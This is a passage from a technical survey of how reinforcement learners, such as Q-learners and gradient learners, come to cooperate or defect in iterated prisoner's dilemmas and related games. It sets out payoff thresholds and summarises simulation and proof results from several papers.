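At γ = 1/2, constant cooperation and constant defection tie, but alternating does better than either, so comparing only the first two would wrongly put the switch to cooperation there. Near a threshold the totals are also close (at γ = 0.7, 10 for constant cooperation and 9.80 for alternating), so a learner with noisy estimates could easily settle on the wrong reply.

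Since T − P equals greed plus R − P, and R − S equals fear plus R − P, the two thresholds are greed/(greed + R − P) and greed/(fear + R − P). Cooperation therefore requires more patience as greed rises. Alternating is the best reply for some range of discount factors only if greed exceeds fear. Lowering the temptation by one point to T = 4, as in the prisoner's dilemma of Leibo and colleagues, makes greed and fear both 1 and puts all three thresholds at 1/3, which halves the patience that cooperation needs.

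In chicken, with Littman and Stone's payoffs, a learner facing tit-for-tat should alternate between defecting and cooperating when its discount factor γ is below 1/3, and always cooperate when γ is above 1/3. Constant defection is never best. In assurance, greed is negative, so a learner that starts out cooperating with tit-for-tat should continue whatever γ is. It can still get stuck in mutual defection after an accidental defection. To restore cooperation, it has to accept 0 instead of 1 for one round, which is worthwhile only if γ exceeds (P − S)/(R − S) = 1/3.

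### Early experiments with Q-learners

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a variety of Q-learners against tit-for-tat, and all of them learned to play optimally. Whether optimal play means cooperating depends on the discount factor, but the result is consistent with Q1's success against Godfather.

The same learners had difficulty against another Q-learner. Sandholm and Crites give two reasons: the opponent was also learning, which made the environment non-stationary, and it did not start with a policy designed to encourage cooperation, whereas tit-for-tat rewards cooperation from the first round.

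They varied how much history the learners received, how long they explored, and whether they stored their estimates in a table or in a recurrent neural network, which can in theory retain information from arbitrarily far back. Longer histories, longer exploration and tables worked best, though the advantage of tables over the networks of 1996 may not hold for later networks. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two Q-learners that remember one round can learn to cooperate under some conditions, so the difficulty with a second learner is not universal.

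### How much reciprocity is enough

Tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, but most opponents are less consistent. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) work out how consistent an opponent must be for cooperating with it to yield a higher payoff than defecting.

The model is a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b, with b > c. A defector loses and gives nothing. In the usual notation, T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) both equal c, so cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c whatever the other player does.

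The players use *reactive strategies*, which are memory-one strategies that ignore the player's own last move. Such a strategy cooperates with probability p after the other player has cooperated and with probability q after the other player has defected. Wolfe and Plotkin call q *forgiveness*. The difference r = p − q is the *degree of reciprocity*. Tit-for-tat has r = 1, while always cooperate and always defect both have r = 0 because neither responds to the other player's moves.

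Suppose that in the long run the learner cooperates in a fraction x₁ of rounds. The opponent then cooperates in a fraction

$$x_2 = p_2 x_1 + q_2(1-x_1) = q_2 + r_2 x_1,$$

and the learner's average payoff per round is

$$b x_2 - c x_1 = b q_2 + (b r_2 - c)\,x_1.$$

The learner's own cooperation appears only in the last term. More cooperation raises its payoff if r₂ > c/b and lowers it if r₂ < c/b.

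Take b = 1 and c = 1/2, so that the threshold is 1/2, and compare two opponents that are equally likely to return cooperation:

| Opponent | p | q | r | Learner always cooperates | Learner always defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Lenient | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A learner that improves its own payoff will learn to cooperate with the strict opponent and defect against the lenient one. The lenient opponent is at least as likely as the strict one to cooperate after either move, but it cooperates 60% of the time even with a player that always defects.

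This calculation uses long-run averages, which amounts to a discount factor γ close to 1. For a less patient learner, cooperating now lowers its payoff by c and raises the probability that the opponent cooperates next round by r, which is worth γrb today. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile when γr > c/b. With tit-for-tat, r is 1 and the condition becomes γ > c/b. Both earlier thresholds also reduce to this condition in this game. A learner facing a weaker reciprocator must be more patient to benefit from cooperating, and if r is below c/b, no amount of patience is enough.

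*Generous tit-for-tat* always cooperates after cooperation and sometimes cooperates after defection. In this game, the most forgiving version that does not make defection profitable has q = 1 − c/b, so r = c/b. The coefficient of x₁ is then zero, and a player facing this strategy earns b − c whatever it does.

### Gradient learners with one learning rate and with many

Wolfe and Plotkin simulate 2,500 learners, each starting with a random p and a random q. At each step, every learner plays a long repeated game with each member of the population, including a copy of itself. It then works out which small change to its own p and q would raise its average payoff fastest if everyone else stayed the same, and moves in that direction by an amount proportional to its learning rate. All learners update at once. They are naive learners in the sense used here, but they have unusually good information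 because they know the exact slope of their payoff.

The simulations use b = 1 and c = 1/2. They keep p and q between 0.001 and 0.999, so even a learner at "always defect" cooperates about once in a thousand rounds. This prevents the opening move from determining everything that follows.

When every learner has a learning rate of 0.2, the population ends at always defect and earns almost nothing. When the learners are just as selfish and no more far-sighted, but their rates vary evenly between 0.01 and 0.39 with the same average, the population ends at generous tit-for-tat, with q close to 1/2 and payoffs close to the 0.5 that full cooperation would give.

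Forgiveness collapses at first in both populations. The average degree of reciprocity in a random population is zero, and only about one learner in eight is above the threshold of 1/2. Cooperating therefore lowers a learner's payoff against the population as a whole, and every learner can raise its payoff by lowering both p and q. The fast learners soon come close to always defecting.

The outcome for slow learners depends on how rarely defectors cooperate. A player uses p only after its opponent has cooperated, which a constant defector does once in a thousand rounds. It uses q in the other 999. Against a population of defectors, the payoff-improving direction therefore reduces q 999 times as fast as p. A slow learner that started at p = 0.95 and q = 0.5 may have hardly moved by the time most of the others are defecting. From then on, its q falls close to zero while its p barely changes,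 so it ends up close to tit-for-tat.

Wolfe and Plotkin give a formula for how long a learner's q takes to fall in a population that already always defects. Starting from q = 0.5, a learner with a rate of 0.01 needs 100 steps, and one with a rate of 0.2 needs five. In both cases, p falls by only about 0.0005. Slow learning helps because q falls later, when its fall no longer reduces reciprocity much. If everyone learns at the same rate, they all go through the early phase of falling p and q together, and the highest values of p disappear.

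The learners then reach an unforgiving state in which they all have the minimum q and only p still changes, mostly very slowly. The population with mixed learning rates now has more constant defectors and a lower average p than the other population. But its highest values of p are higher, and these matter more than the average.

Two learners with high p can sustain a long run of mutual cooperation once one of them happens to start it, so each has a lot to gain from becoming still more reciprocal. By Wolfe and Plotkin's gradient formula, if a learner has a degree of reciprocity of 0.9, one opponent with the same degree pushes the learner's p up about 42 times as hard as one constant defector pushes it down. For a learner that always defects, the ratio is only about 1.5. Strong reciprocators can therefore raise each other's p even when they are heavily outnumbered. In the simulation, some of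 them reach the maximum p and begin to forgive before any of the learners that always defect has stopped doing so.

Wolfe and Plotkin also switched the learning rates at the start of the unforgiving state. The population that began with mixed rates still reached generous tit-for-tat when they gave all its members the same, sufficiently low rate from then on. The population that began with a single rate still ended at always defect when they gave its members different rates. Variation in rates therefore matters early, when it preserves reciprocity that the population had from the beginning, but it cannot create reciprocity.

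By step 5,800, every learner in the mixed population has the maximum p, and forgiveness averages 0.41. Forgiveness keeps rising while the others' degree of reciprocity is above 1/2. Once average forgiveness approaches 1/2, a few very forgiving learners find they can gain by defecting, and the rest respond by forgiving slightly less. All but one of the defectors then return to the maximum p.

That last learner still had a p of about 0.68 when the simulation stopped at step 25,000. To see where the population was heading, Wolfe and Plotkin continued with a weighted sample of 125 learners, multiplied their learning rates by 100 and ran ten billion more updates. All of them, including the outlier, ended very close to generous tit-for-tat. The final convergence is therefore an extrapolation from a smaller, faster-learning population, though the original population was already cooperating almost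 fully.

### What is proved and how far the simulations reach

The c/b threshold is exact for reactive strategies in this game. Wolfe and Plotkin also prove several results about the population, but not that mixed learning rates produce cooperation.

For the unforgiving state, the proof uses the average of (bs − c)(s + 1) over the population, where s is each member's degree of reciprocity. If this average is positive and q stays at its minimum, everyone reaches tit-for-tat in finitely many steps. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, a population that is half constant defectors has a positive average if the other half has a degree of reciprocity above about 0.78. The assumption about q is the weak point, because Wolfe and Plotkin show that learners start to forgive before they reach tit-for-tat, so their real path differs from the one in the proof.

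The condition for ending at always defect needs no such assumption, but it is very strict. It treats strong reciprocators as having the largest influence they could have on any learner, so one learner at maximum reciprocity among 2,500 is enough to make the condition fail. Neither simulated population meets either condition when it enters the unforgiving state. The single-rate population meets the condition for always defect by step 1,900, so the evidence for its outcome is simulation up to that step and proof afterwards. The mixed population starts forgiving before it meets the condition for tit-for-tat, and only simulation supports its route to cooperation.

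Wolfe and Plotkin also prove that, when everyone has the maximum p, nobody gains by changing q only if the whole population plays generous tit-for-tat. But if all the learners become slightly more forgiving, their degree of reciprocity falls below c/b and defection earns more than cooperation. If they also share one strategy and one learning rate (at most 0.25 with these payoffs), they provably never return to generous tit-for-tat.

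In simulations of 250 learners, Wolfe and Plotkin shifted the strategies of a random share by up to 0.01. They ran 500 trials on populations with mixed rates and 500 on populations with a single rate. Every learner returned to the maximum p in every mixed-rate trial, and none did in any single-rate trial.

The main comparison uses a single benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c = 2. Wolfe and Plotkin varied this ratio together with the spread of learning rates in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, with 25 populations for each combination. Cooperation became more common as b/c rose, and a wider spread of rates allowed it at lower ratios, though at some ratios no spread was enough. Variation in learning rates therefore matters most at intermediate ratios, including b/c = 2, where it determines whether the population cooperates.

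Population size mainly affected how predictable the result was. With 10 learners, the same settings often led to cooperation in some populations and defection in others. With 1,000, nearly all populations with the same settings ended the same way. This fits the slow-learner explanation, because a small population may by chance contain no learner that is both slow and highly reciprocal.

Random errors can replace mixed learning rates. When Wolfe and Plotkin added a little noise to each update, a population with a single learning rate also reached something like generous tit-for-tat. Noise did not help isolated pairs in the same way. Of 1,000 pairs of noisy learners, 98.9% fell below 5% cooperation. A pair has no other strategies to draw on if both members start to defect.

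### Populations whose members change partners

An earlier model produced cooperation without any variation in learning rates. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) had 1,000 gradient learners play a game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, each using a full memory-one strategy. When the learners stayed in fixed pairs, most pairs ended near mutual defection, as naive gradient learners in pairs usually do. When every learner got a random new partner before each update, the average payoff first fell and then rose to 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. The same happened when the learners instead tried a nearby strategy and kept it if it earned a higher payoff against the current partner.

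This seems to conflict with the collapse of Wolfe and Plotkin's single-rate population. Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the difference to the brief encounters in the earlier model, where random partners could act like the noise that helped their own learners cooperate. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because McAvoy and colleagues also found cooperation in an infinite population of reactive players, where each strategy follows its average gradient and chance pairings have no effect.

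The payoffs may account for part of the difference. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a learner surrounded by defectors who reciprocate a little loses 1 by cooperating once (it gets 0 instead of 1). If the opponent responds, the learner gains 4 in the next round (5 instead of 1), so cooperating is worthwhile if the opponent's degree of reciprocity exceeds 1/4. In the game with b = 1 and c = 1/2, it must exceed 1/2. Escaping from mutual defection is therefore considerably easier with the 5, 3, 1 and 0 payoffs, which McAvoy and colleagues used. Their main starting distribution also favoured probabilities near 0 and 1, so more learners started close to tit-for-tat, although evenly spread starting probabilities gave similar results in their simulations of individual learners.

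Learners' starting strategies affect whether they end up cooperating, even when those strategies all produce full cooperation at first. Two gradient learners that both begin with always cooperate will end in mutual defection, while two that begin with tit-for-tat will keep cooperating. This is because a player that always cooperates has a degree of reciprocity of zero, so its partner gains by defecting. If a whole population begins at always defect, it will keep defecting however often its members change partners.

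McAvoy and colleagues found that changing partners helps in several other games:

- In a prisoner's dilemma where taking turns pays more than mutual cooperation (T = 9, R = 3, P = 0, S = −1), large groups learned to alternate and averaged 4, while most fixed pairs defected.
- In chicken, large groups reached the best possible average payoff.
- In stag hunts they did so too, provided that the average of T and S was above P. Littman and Stone's version of assurance lies exactly on that boundary, since both are 1.

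The battle of the sexes, in which two players want to go out together but prefer different events, gave the opposite result. Fixed pairs did well because one partner could settle into giving way. Average payoffs stayed lower in a population with changing partners, where two learners that were both used to giving way, or both used to insisting, could meet.

All these learners improve their strategies in small steps. Populations can also change by imitation, with players copying those who earn more. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses a case in which each player follows a fixed sequence of moves rather than reciprocating individual moves, and a pair starts again from the beginning whenever their moves differ. Stable cooperation then has to begin with some rounds of mutual defection, because otherwise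 a player could defect on a cooperator, restart and do it again without penalty.

The payoffs determine how long this opening period must be. A player who defects on a cooperator gains T − R once, then loses R − P in each opening round it has to repeat. For very patient players, the number of opening defections must therefore exceed (T − R)/(R − P). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this ratio is 1, so one opening defection would only cancel the gain and two are necessary. Russell and colleagues find that populations tend to settle on longer openings than they need, because populations can reach them from a wider range of starting points.

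## Two Q-learners that remember nothing

In the prisoner's dilemmas described so far, lasting cooperation depended on at least one player responding to the other's moves. A Q-learner without memory cannot do that, and two Q0 learners with T = 5 and R = 3 ended close to mutual defection. But *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) found that memoryless Q-learners cooperate much of the time in prisoner's dilemmas with other payoffs.

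### A shared investment

Alice and Bob each have two dollars and choose, at the same moment, whether to invest them in a common pool or keep them. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and they split it equally even if only one of them invested. Investing is cooperation and keeping the money is defection:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice cooperates | 2g, 2g | g, 2 + g |
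| Alice defects | 2 + g, g | 2, 2 |

The payoffs are T = 2 + g, R = 2g, P = 2 and S = g. A player who invests two dollars gets only g of them back, so defecting earns 2 − g more whatever the other player does. Greed and fear therefore both equal 2 − g, and mutual defection is the only one-shot equilibrium for every g in the range. The value of g affects how large this advantage is relative to R − P, the amount each player gains if both cooperate instead of both defecting.

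| g | T, R, P, S | T − R | R − P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 3.2, 2.4, 2, 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.5, 3, 2, 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.8 | 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

In Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, both learners had a learning rate of 0.05, a discount factor of 0.9 and an exploration rate of 0.1. Their starting estimates were higher than any total they could earn by cooperating. The pairs learned mutual defection only when g was low. When g was high they mostly cooperated, but at irregular intervals both switched briefly to defection and then back. These cycles continued to the end of the runs.

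### How the two sets of estimates move together

Suppose that a learner's estimates for its two moves are nearly equal, at about Q. After a payoff of r, the estimate for the move it has just made changes by roughly

$$\alpha\,(r + \gamma Q - Q) \;=\; 0.05\,(r - 0.1\,Q).$$

The estimate rises if the payoff is above a tenth of Q and falls if it is below. The table shows this for two cases where the learners have been cooperating for some time. Q is about 23 when g is 1.2 and about 35 when g is 1.8.

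| Learner's move, opponent's move | Estimate that changes | Change at g = 1.2 | Change at g = 1.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C, C | cooperating | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| D, C | defecting | +0.045 | +0.015 |
| D, D | defecting | −0.015 | −0.075 |
| C, D | cooperating | −0.055 | −0.085 |

In this example, g = 1.8 and both players initially prefer to cooperate. Alice occasionally defects by accident, earns 3.8 instead of 3.6, and raises her estimate for defecting a little. After enough of these accidents, her estimate for defecting exceeds her estimate for cooperating, and she starts to defect on purpose.

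Bob is still cooperating and now gets 1.8 a round. His estimate for cooperating drops by about 0.085 each time, so he soon prefers defection too. Both players then get 2 a round, and their estimates for defecting fall almost as quickly. Their estimates for cooperating hardly change meanwhile, because each cooperates in only one round in twenty. Defecting soon has the lower estimate for both, and they return to cooperation at nearly the same time.

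Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. The players explore independently, but their payoffs depend on both moves, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together. Alice therefore learns about cooperating mostly from rounds in which Bob cooperated, and about defecting mostly from rounds in which he defected. In effect, she compares 3.6 with 2, but in a single round she should compare 3.6 with 3.8 if Bob cooperates, or 1.8 with 2 if he defects.

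Bob switches to defection because cooperating has begun to give him low payoffs, not to retaliate against Alice. He has no record of her last move and no rule for responding to it. He would also switch if the pool had lost money for some unrelated reason.

At g = 1.2, the same steps favour defection much more. Each accidental defection against a cooperator raises the estimate for defecting three times as much as at g = 1.8, while each round of mutual defection lowers it only a fifth as much.

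### The exploration threshold

To analyse the cycles, Banchio and Mantegazza let the updates become ever smaller and more frequent. The random process then turns into a set of differential equations, which they solve for two players with identical starting estimates. Cooperation can last only if the exploration rate ε is below

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

The threshold is about 18% for g = 1.2, 42% for g = 1.5 and 67% for g = 1.8. Above it, every starting point leads to mutual defection. Below it, some starting estimates lead to defection, and others lead to a point where both moves have the same estimate and the players divide their time between the two moves. Players with g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1 would prefer cooperation about 99% of the time, according to Banchio and Mantegazza's formula.

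The assumption of identical starting estimates is restrictive because the equations are chaotic without it. Tiny differences at the start grow until the paths no longer resemble each other. In the example Banchio and Mantegazza plot, the players still spend over 90% of the time close to the line where both moves have equal estimates, and the formula fits the simulated learners reasonably well.

Exploration matters here because it sets how fast a learner updates the move it currently ranks lower. Banchio and Mantegazza show that uneven updating is the underlying cause. They prove that for any prisoner's dilemma, some range of updating speeds produces a cooperative balance point of this kind, and that a learner that updates both moves equally fast ends up preferring the dominant action.

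One way to equalise the speeds is to tell the learner, after every round, what its other move would have earned. In the investment game, defecting always earns 2 − g more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does, so every update moves the gap between the two estimates closer to 2 − g in favour of defection. With g = 1.8, defection ends up ahead by 0.2 and the cycles stop.

### Defection traps

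The high starting estimates in these simulations probably helped the learners cooperate. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, uses starting estimates that are less favourable to cooperation. His prisoner's dilemma has T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = −0.5. He scales the estimates to be comparable with payoffs per round, and starts both players at 1 for defecting and 0.95 for cooperating, as if they had been defecting for a long time.

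The players are then in what Compte calls a trap. If one cooperates alone, it gets −0.5, which confirms that defecting is better. They can get out only if both try cooperating in the same round. With an exploration rate of 0.1, this happens about once in 400 rounds.

Even then, a single joint trial may change very little. With Compte's discount factor of 0.95, it raises the estimate for cooperating from 0.95 to 0.96 if the learning rate is 0.1, and to 1.00 if the learning rate is 0.5. In 90 simulations of 10,000 rounds for each setting, no pair with a learning rate of 0.1 escaped, even at an exploration rate of 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, many did:

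| Exploration rate | Runs that left defection | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.025 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 27% | 11% |
| 0.075 | 67% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 16% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 7% |

The last column follows from the average payoffs. T and S average 1 in this game, the same as P, so only mutual cooperation raises the average above 1. More exploration helps the players escape the trap, but beyond a rate of about 0.075 they cooperate less overall. Exploration also causes accidental defections, which end cooperation sooner, and a high learning rate makes each one change the Q-values more.

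Between cooperation and the trap, Compte finds *disorganized phases*, in which the players mostly defect together or make different moves. While their estimates lie between 1 and 2, making the same move raises each player's estimate for cooperating relative to the one for defecting, because joint cooperation raises the former and joint defection lowers the latter. Making different moves has the opposite effect on both players.

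The players rarely switch at the same moment, so one usually defects on the other for a while. A disorganized phase can synchronize them again, after which they return to cooperation together. But joint defection also lowers the high estimates that make a return possible. If the phase lasts too long, the estimates fall to about 1, where joint defection no longer makes defecting look worse, and the players are trapped again.

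Randomness in the payoffs can also move the learners out of mutual defection. Compte ran a version with S = 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, in which players' payoffs depended partly on luck. When both had the same luck, a run of bad rounds could simultaneously lower both players' estimates for defecting and restart cooperation without any joint exploration. Both players then cooperated in 48% of rounds at an exploration rate of 0.05, but only 23% at 0.1 and 6% at 0.25. When each player's luck was independent, mutual cooperation never exceeded 9% of rounds, because one player would be ready to cooperate while the other was still defecting.

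Two learners can also end up choosing different moves because one is more inclined to cooperate than the other. Compte let players add a fixed bonus to their estimate for cooperating when they chose a move. In the game without luck, giving both players a bonus of 0.04 raised mutual cooperation from 16% to 74% of rounds. When only one player had a bonus, of 0.08, the other learned to defect against it and earned 1.89, while the player with the bonus earned 0.50. In the version with shared luck, giving only one player a bonus of 0.12 led to the other earning 2.2, which is more than R and therefore counts as exploitation in the sense used here.

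These games all have the same order of payoffs, but memoryless learners may mostly cooperate, mostly defect or alternate between the two, depending on the size of the payoffs, the learning and exploration rates, and their initial estimates.

### Whether the cooperation lasts

Xu and Zhao (*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, 2024, revised August 2026) argue that cooperation of this kind is temporary. They study a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, with learners that explore at a constant rate. Without exploration, a pair always settles permanently on one outcome, which may be mutual cooperation. But they prove that when the exploration rate is positive and very small, the pair spends almost all of its time in mutual defection in the long run.

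The proof rests on the same asymmetry as Compte's traps. A series of widely spaced exploratory moves by single players can take a pair from cooperation to defection, but leaving settled mutual defection requires both players to explore at once. With an exploration rate of 1%, at least one player makes its lower-ranked move about once in 100 rounds, but both do so in the same round only about once in 40,000. The ratio between these frequencies grows as the exploration rate falls.

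This result concerns a different limit from Banchio and Mantegazza's finding that less exploration favours cooperation, which it seems to contradict. Banchio and Mantegazza keep the exploration rate fixed and let the size of each update shrink towards zero, which removes the random fluctuations that could push a pair out of its cycle. Xu and Zhao keep the learning rate fixed, let exploration become rare and let the learners run as long as necessary. Actual learners make updates of nonzero size over a limited number of rounds, so neither limit describes them exactly.

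The wait can also be extremely long. Xu and Zhao measured it mainly in a pricing game in which two firms each choose among 100 prices and the firm with the lower price takes the whole market. The time to reach the equilibrium rose very steeply with the discount factor. They attribute this to exploration of bad moves. When a Q-learner tries a bad move, the update adds the discounted value of its best move to the payoff. If γ = 0.9 and the best estimate is 35, a bad move that earns only 1.8 still gets a target of 1.8 + 31.5 = 33.3. Bad moves therefore keep regaining high estimates that the learner has to unlearn, which delays the equilibrium.

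So the discount factor matters a great deal between two learners, although it didn't affect which move a memoryless learner came to prefer against an opponent with a fixed rate of cooperation. The learning rate has a less regular effect. At a discount factor of 0.75, lowering the learning rate first lengthened the wait, then shortened it sharply, then lengthened it again. At discount factors of 0.5 and 0.25, lowering the learning rate only lengthened the wait.

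Xu and Zhao report similar patterns in the prisoner's dilemma, and they call the coupled cycles "the appearance rather than the essence" of the phenomenon. That seems slightly too dismissive for the two-move game, where the cycles explain why defection becomes less attractive so soon after both players adopt it. But their result is good evidence against treating the cycles as a permanent outcome. Their proof also depends on how the learners explore. They note that Dolgopolov showed in 2024 that, under certain conditions, mutual cooperation can survive in the long run if learners are less likely to try a move the lower its estimated value is.

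### Whether it counts as cooperation

Judged only by their moves and payoffs, pairs with a high g cooperate for as long as the cycles last. Banchio and Mantegazza go further and call spontaneous coupling a form of collusion. They argue that an observer who saw only the outcomes could not tell it apart from a cartel whose members monitor each other imperfectly and punish suspected cheating.

One objection is that neither agent punishes a deviator. At g = 1.8, Alice can defect once, gain an extra 0.2 and usually suffer no consequence. If she keeps defecting, Bob eventually defects too and her payoff falls to 2, but this happens through his learning rather than a policy of punishing her.

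It may be more useful to test how cooperation changes as the players' estimates improve. Accurate estimates support cooperation against tit-for-tat, since at g = 1.8 cooperating is the best reply for any learner with a discount factor above 0.11. But they end cooperation between two memoryless learners, which lasts only while neither finds out what defecting against a cooperator is worth. This also makes cooperation between memoryless learners comparatively easy to prevent. Google already tells bidders in its display advertising auctions the minimum bid that would have won. By Banchio and Mantegazza's results, this kind of information lets a learner work out what its other moves would have earned.

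## Two Q-learners that remember the last round

A Q-learner whose state is the outcome of the last round can respond to a defection, unlike a memoryless learner. Its table has eight entries, one for each of the two moves after each of the four outcomes. The moves with the higher value after each outcome form a memory-one strategy. There are 2⁴ = 16 such strategies, including always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift.

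Two of these learners can punish each other, so their cooperation no longer has to depend on mistaken estimates. But cooperating must still yield a higher return than defecting, and the learners must learn to cooperate.

### Three strategies that are best replies to themselves

In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) have two learners take turns. Player 1 learns the best strategy against a fixed player 2, then player 2 learns against player 1's new strategy, and so on. Each learner faces a fixed opponent while it learns, which restores Q-learning's convergence guarantee. The strategies stop changing only when each is a best reply to the other. Usui and Ueda look for cases where both players use the same strategy.

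A best reply in this sense must specify the better move after every outcome, including those the two players would reach only by mistake. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021), a follow-up on players that remember two rounds, stresses that this makes the concept quite different from a Nash equilibrium. The stricter requirement suits Q-learners because they reach all four outcomes through exploration and learn the value of both moves after each one.

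Of the 16 strategies, three meet the requirement over a range of discount factors:

| Last round (own move, opponent's move) | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C, C | D | C | C |
| C, D | D | D | D |
| D, C | D | D | D |
| D, D | D | D | C |
| Stable if | always | γ > (T − R)/(T − P) | γ > (T − R)/(R − P) |

*Grim trigger* cooperates only after mutual cooperation. A single defection by either player ends the cooperation, and it resumes only if both players cooperate by accident in the same round.

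Always defect is stable in every prisoner's dilemma, because P is always greater than S.

### How patient the learners must be

Suppose that both players use grim trigger and have been cooperating. Continuing earns R in every round, while defecting earns T once and P from then on. Cooperating is better if

$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} > T + \frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma > \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

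After any other outcome, the opponent will defect next, and cooperating once cannot get it to cooperate again, so the learner should defect too.

Win-stay, lose-shift punishes for only one round. A player that defects on it earns T, then both players defect and earn P, and then both cooperate again. Only two rounds differ from steady cooperation, so cooperating is better if

$$R + \gamma R > T + \gamma P, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma > \frac{T-R}{R-P}.$$

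The same comparison applies after mutual defection, because the opponent also cooperates next in that case. After the players make different moves, the opponent defects next. Defecting then earns P instead of S and restores mutual cooperation a round sooner, so it is always better.

| Payoffs T, R, P, S | Greed | R − P | Grim trigger needs γ above | Win-stay, lose-shift needs γ above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
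| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 (impossible) |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 6, 4, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 3.2, 2.4, 2, 1.2 (investment, g = 1.2) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 2 (impossible) |
| 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 (investment, g = 1.8) | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.11 | 0.125 |

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, win-stay, lose-shift is never stable. A defector loses exactly as much in the one round of punishment as it gained by defecting, but the loss comes a round later and is therefore discounted. At γ = 0.9, cooperating with win-stay, lose-shift for ever yields 30, defecting once and then returning to cooperation yields 5 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 30 = 30.2, and defecting for ever yields about 31.1. In general, win-stay, lose-shift can be stable only if greed is smaller than R − P, which in the investment game means that g must exceed 4/3.

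Neither threshold depends on S, and so neither depends on fear, because a player that defects and then returns to the strategy never has to cooperate with a defector. Under tit-for-tat, the returning player does have to cooperate with a defector, so S appears in one of the thresholds for cooperating with tit-for-tat.

### Why tit-for-tat is not among them

If the learner has just cooperated, a tit-for-tat opponent will cooperate now. The learner's best move is therefore the same whether the opponent cooperated or defected in the last round. But a learner using tit-for-tat would cooperate in the first case and defect in the second. Both moves can be best only if they have the same value, which Usui and Ueda show requires T + S = R + P and a discount factor of exactly (T − R)/(R − S).

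In their own explanation, if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the two take turns defecting from then on. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each averages 2.5 a round, and a patient player could get 3 a round by cooperating after one defection instead of retaliating. Two tit-for-tat players can still be in a Nash equilibrium, since that only requires that neither gains by defecting first.

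The count of three also depends on the strategies being deterministic. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* cites earlier work that allows randomised memory-one strategies and finds four types of symmetric equilibrium. In these equilibria, the players both cooperate, both defect, alternate, or use *equalizers*, which are strategies that fix the opponent's payoff whatever the opponent does. Generous tit-for-tat with a degree of reciprocity of c/b is an equalizer. A Q-learner with epsilon-greedy exploration always ranks one move first, so it cannot settle on playing each move with a chosen probability, as this strategy requires.

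### Grim trigger and exploration

Usui and Ueda also ran a Q-learner against fixed opponents, with payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0, a learning rate of 0.2 and an exploration rate of 0.01. Against win-stay, lose-shift, it learned win-stay, lose-shift at γ = 0.9 and always defect at γ = 0.2, consistent with the threshold of 2/3. Against grim trigger, whose threshold is 2/5, it learned grim trigger at both values of γ, although it should have learned to defect at γ = 0.2.

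This happens because a learner can betray grim trigger only once, after which mutual cooperation never returns. In this case, defecting is really worth 6.25 and cooperating 5.25. But with estimates that start at 0, a single update raises the estimate for defecting only to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, while the estimate for cooperating keeps rising as long as the learner cooperates. When Usui and Ueda made the opponent err in 1% of rounds, cooperation could restart, and the learner then learned to defect at γ = 0.2.

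Two grim-trigger players that both explore cooperate very little. Meylahn and Janssen (2021), in *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games*, work out how often such a pair is in each of the four outcomes when each player moves at random in 10% of rounds. They give 2.8% for mutual cooperation, but their four shares add up to more than 1, and rescaling them gives 2.5%. The same calculation for other pairs shows how much the response to a mistake matters:

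| Both players use | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
| --- | --- |
| Always defect | 0.25% |
| Grim trigger | 2.5% |
| Tit-for-tat | 25% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 82% |

After a single accidental defection, two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect once and then both cooperate. Two grim-trigger players return to cooperation only when both cooperate by accident in the same round, which happens about once in 400 rounds.

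With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, remembering the last round does not help the learners cooperate much. The two strategies that remain stable, always defect and grim trigger, both lead to mutual defection most of the time if the learners keep exploring. Lowering the temptation payoff T from 5 to 4 makes win-stay, lose-shift stable for any discount factor above one half.

### Stable pairs in the stag hunt and hawk-dove

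Meylahn and Janssen repeated Usui and Ueda's calculation by computer for all 256 pairs of strategies, including pairs in which the two players use different strategies. They found no further equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma, so no two deterministic memory-one strategies form a stable pair in which one player exploits the other.

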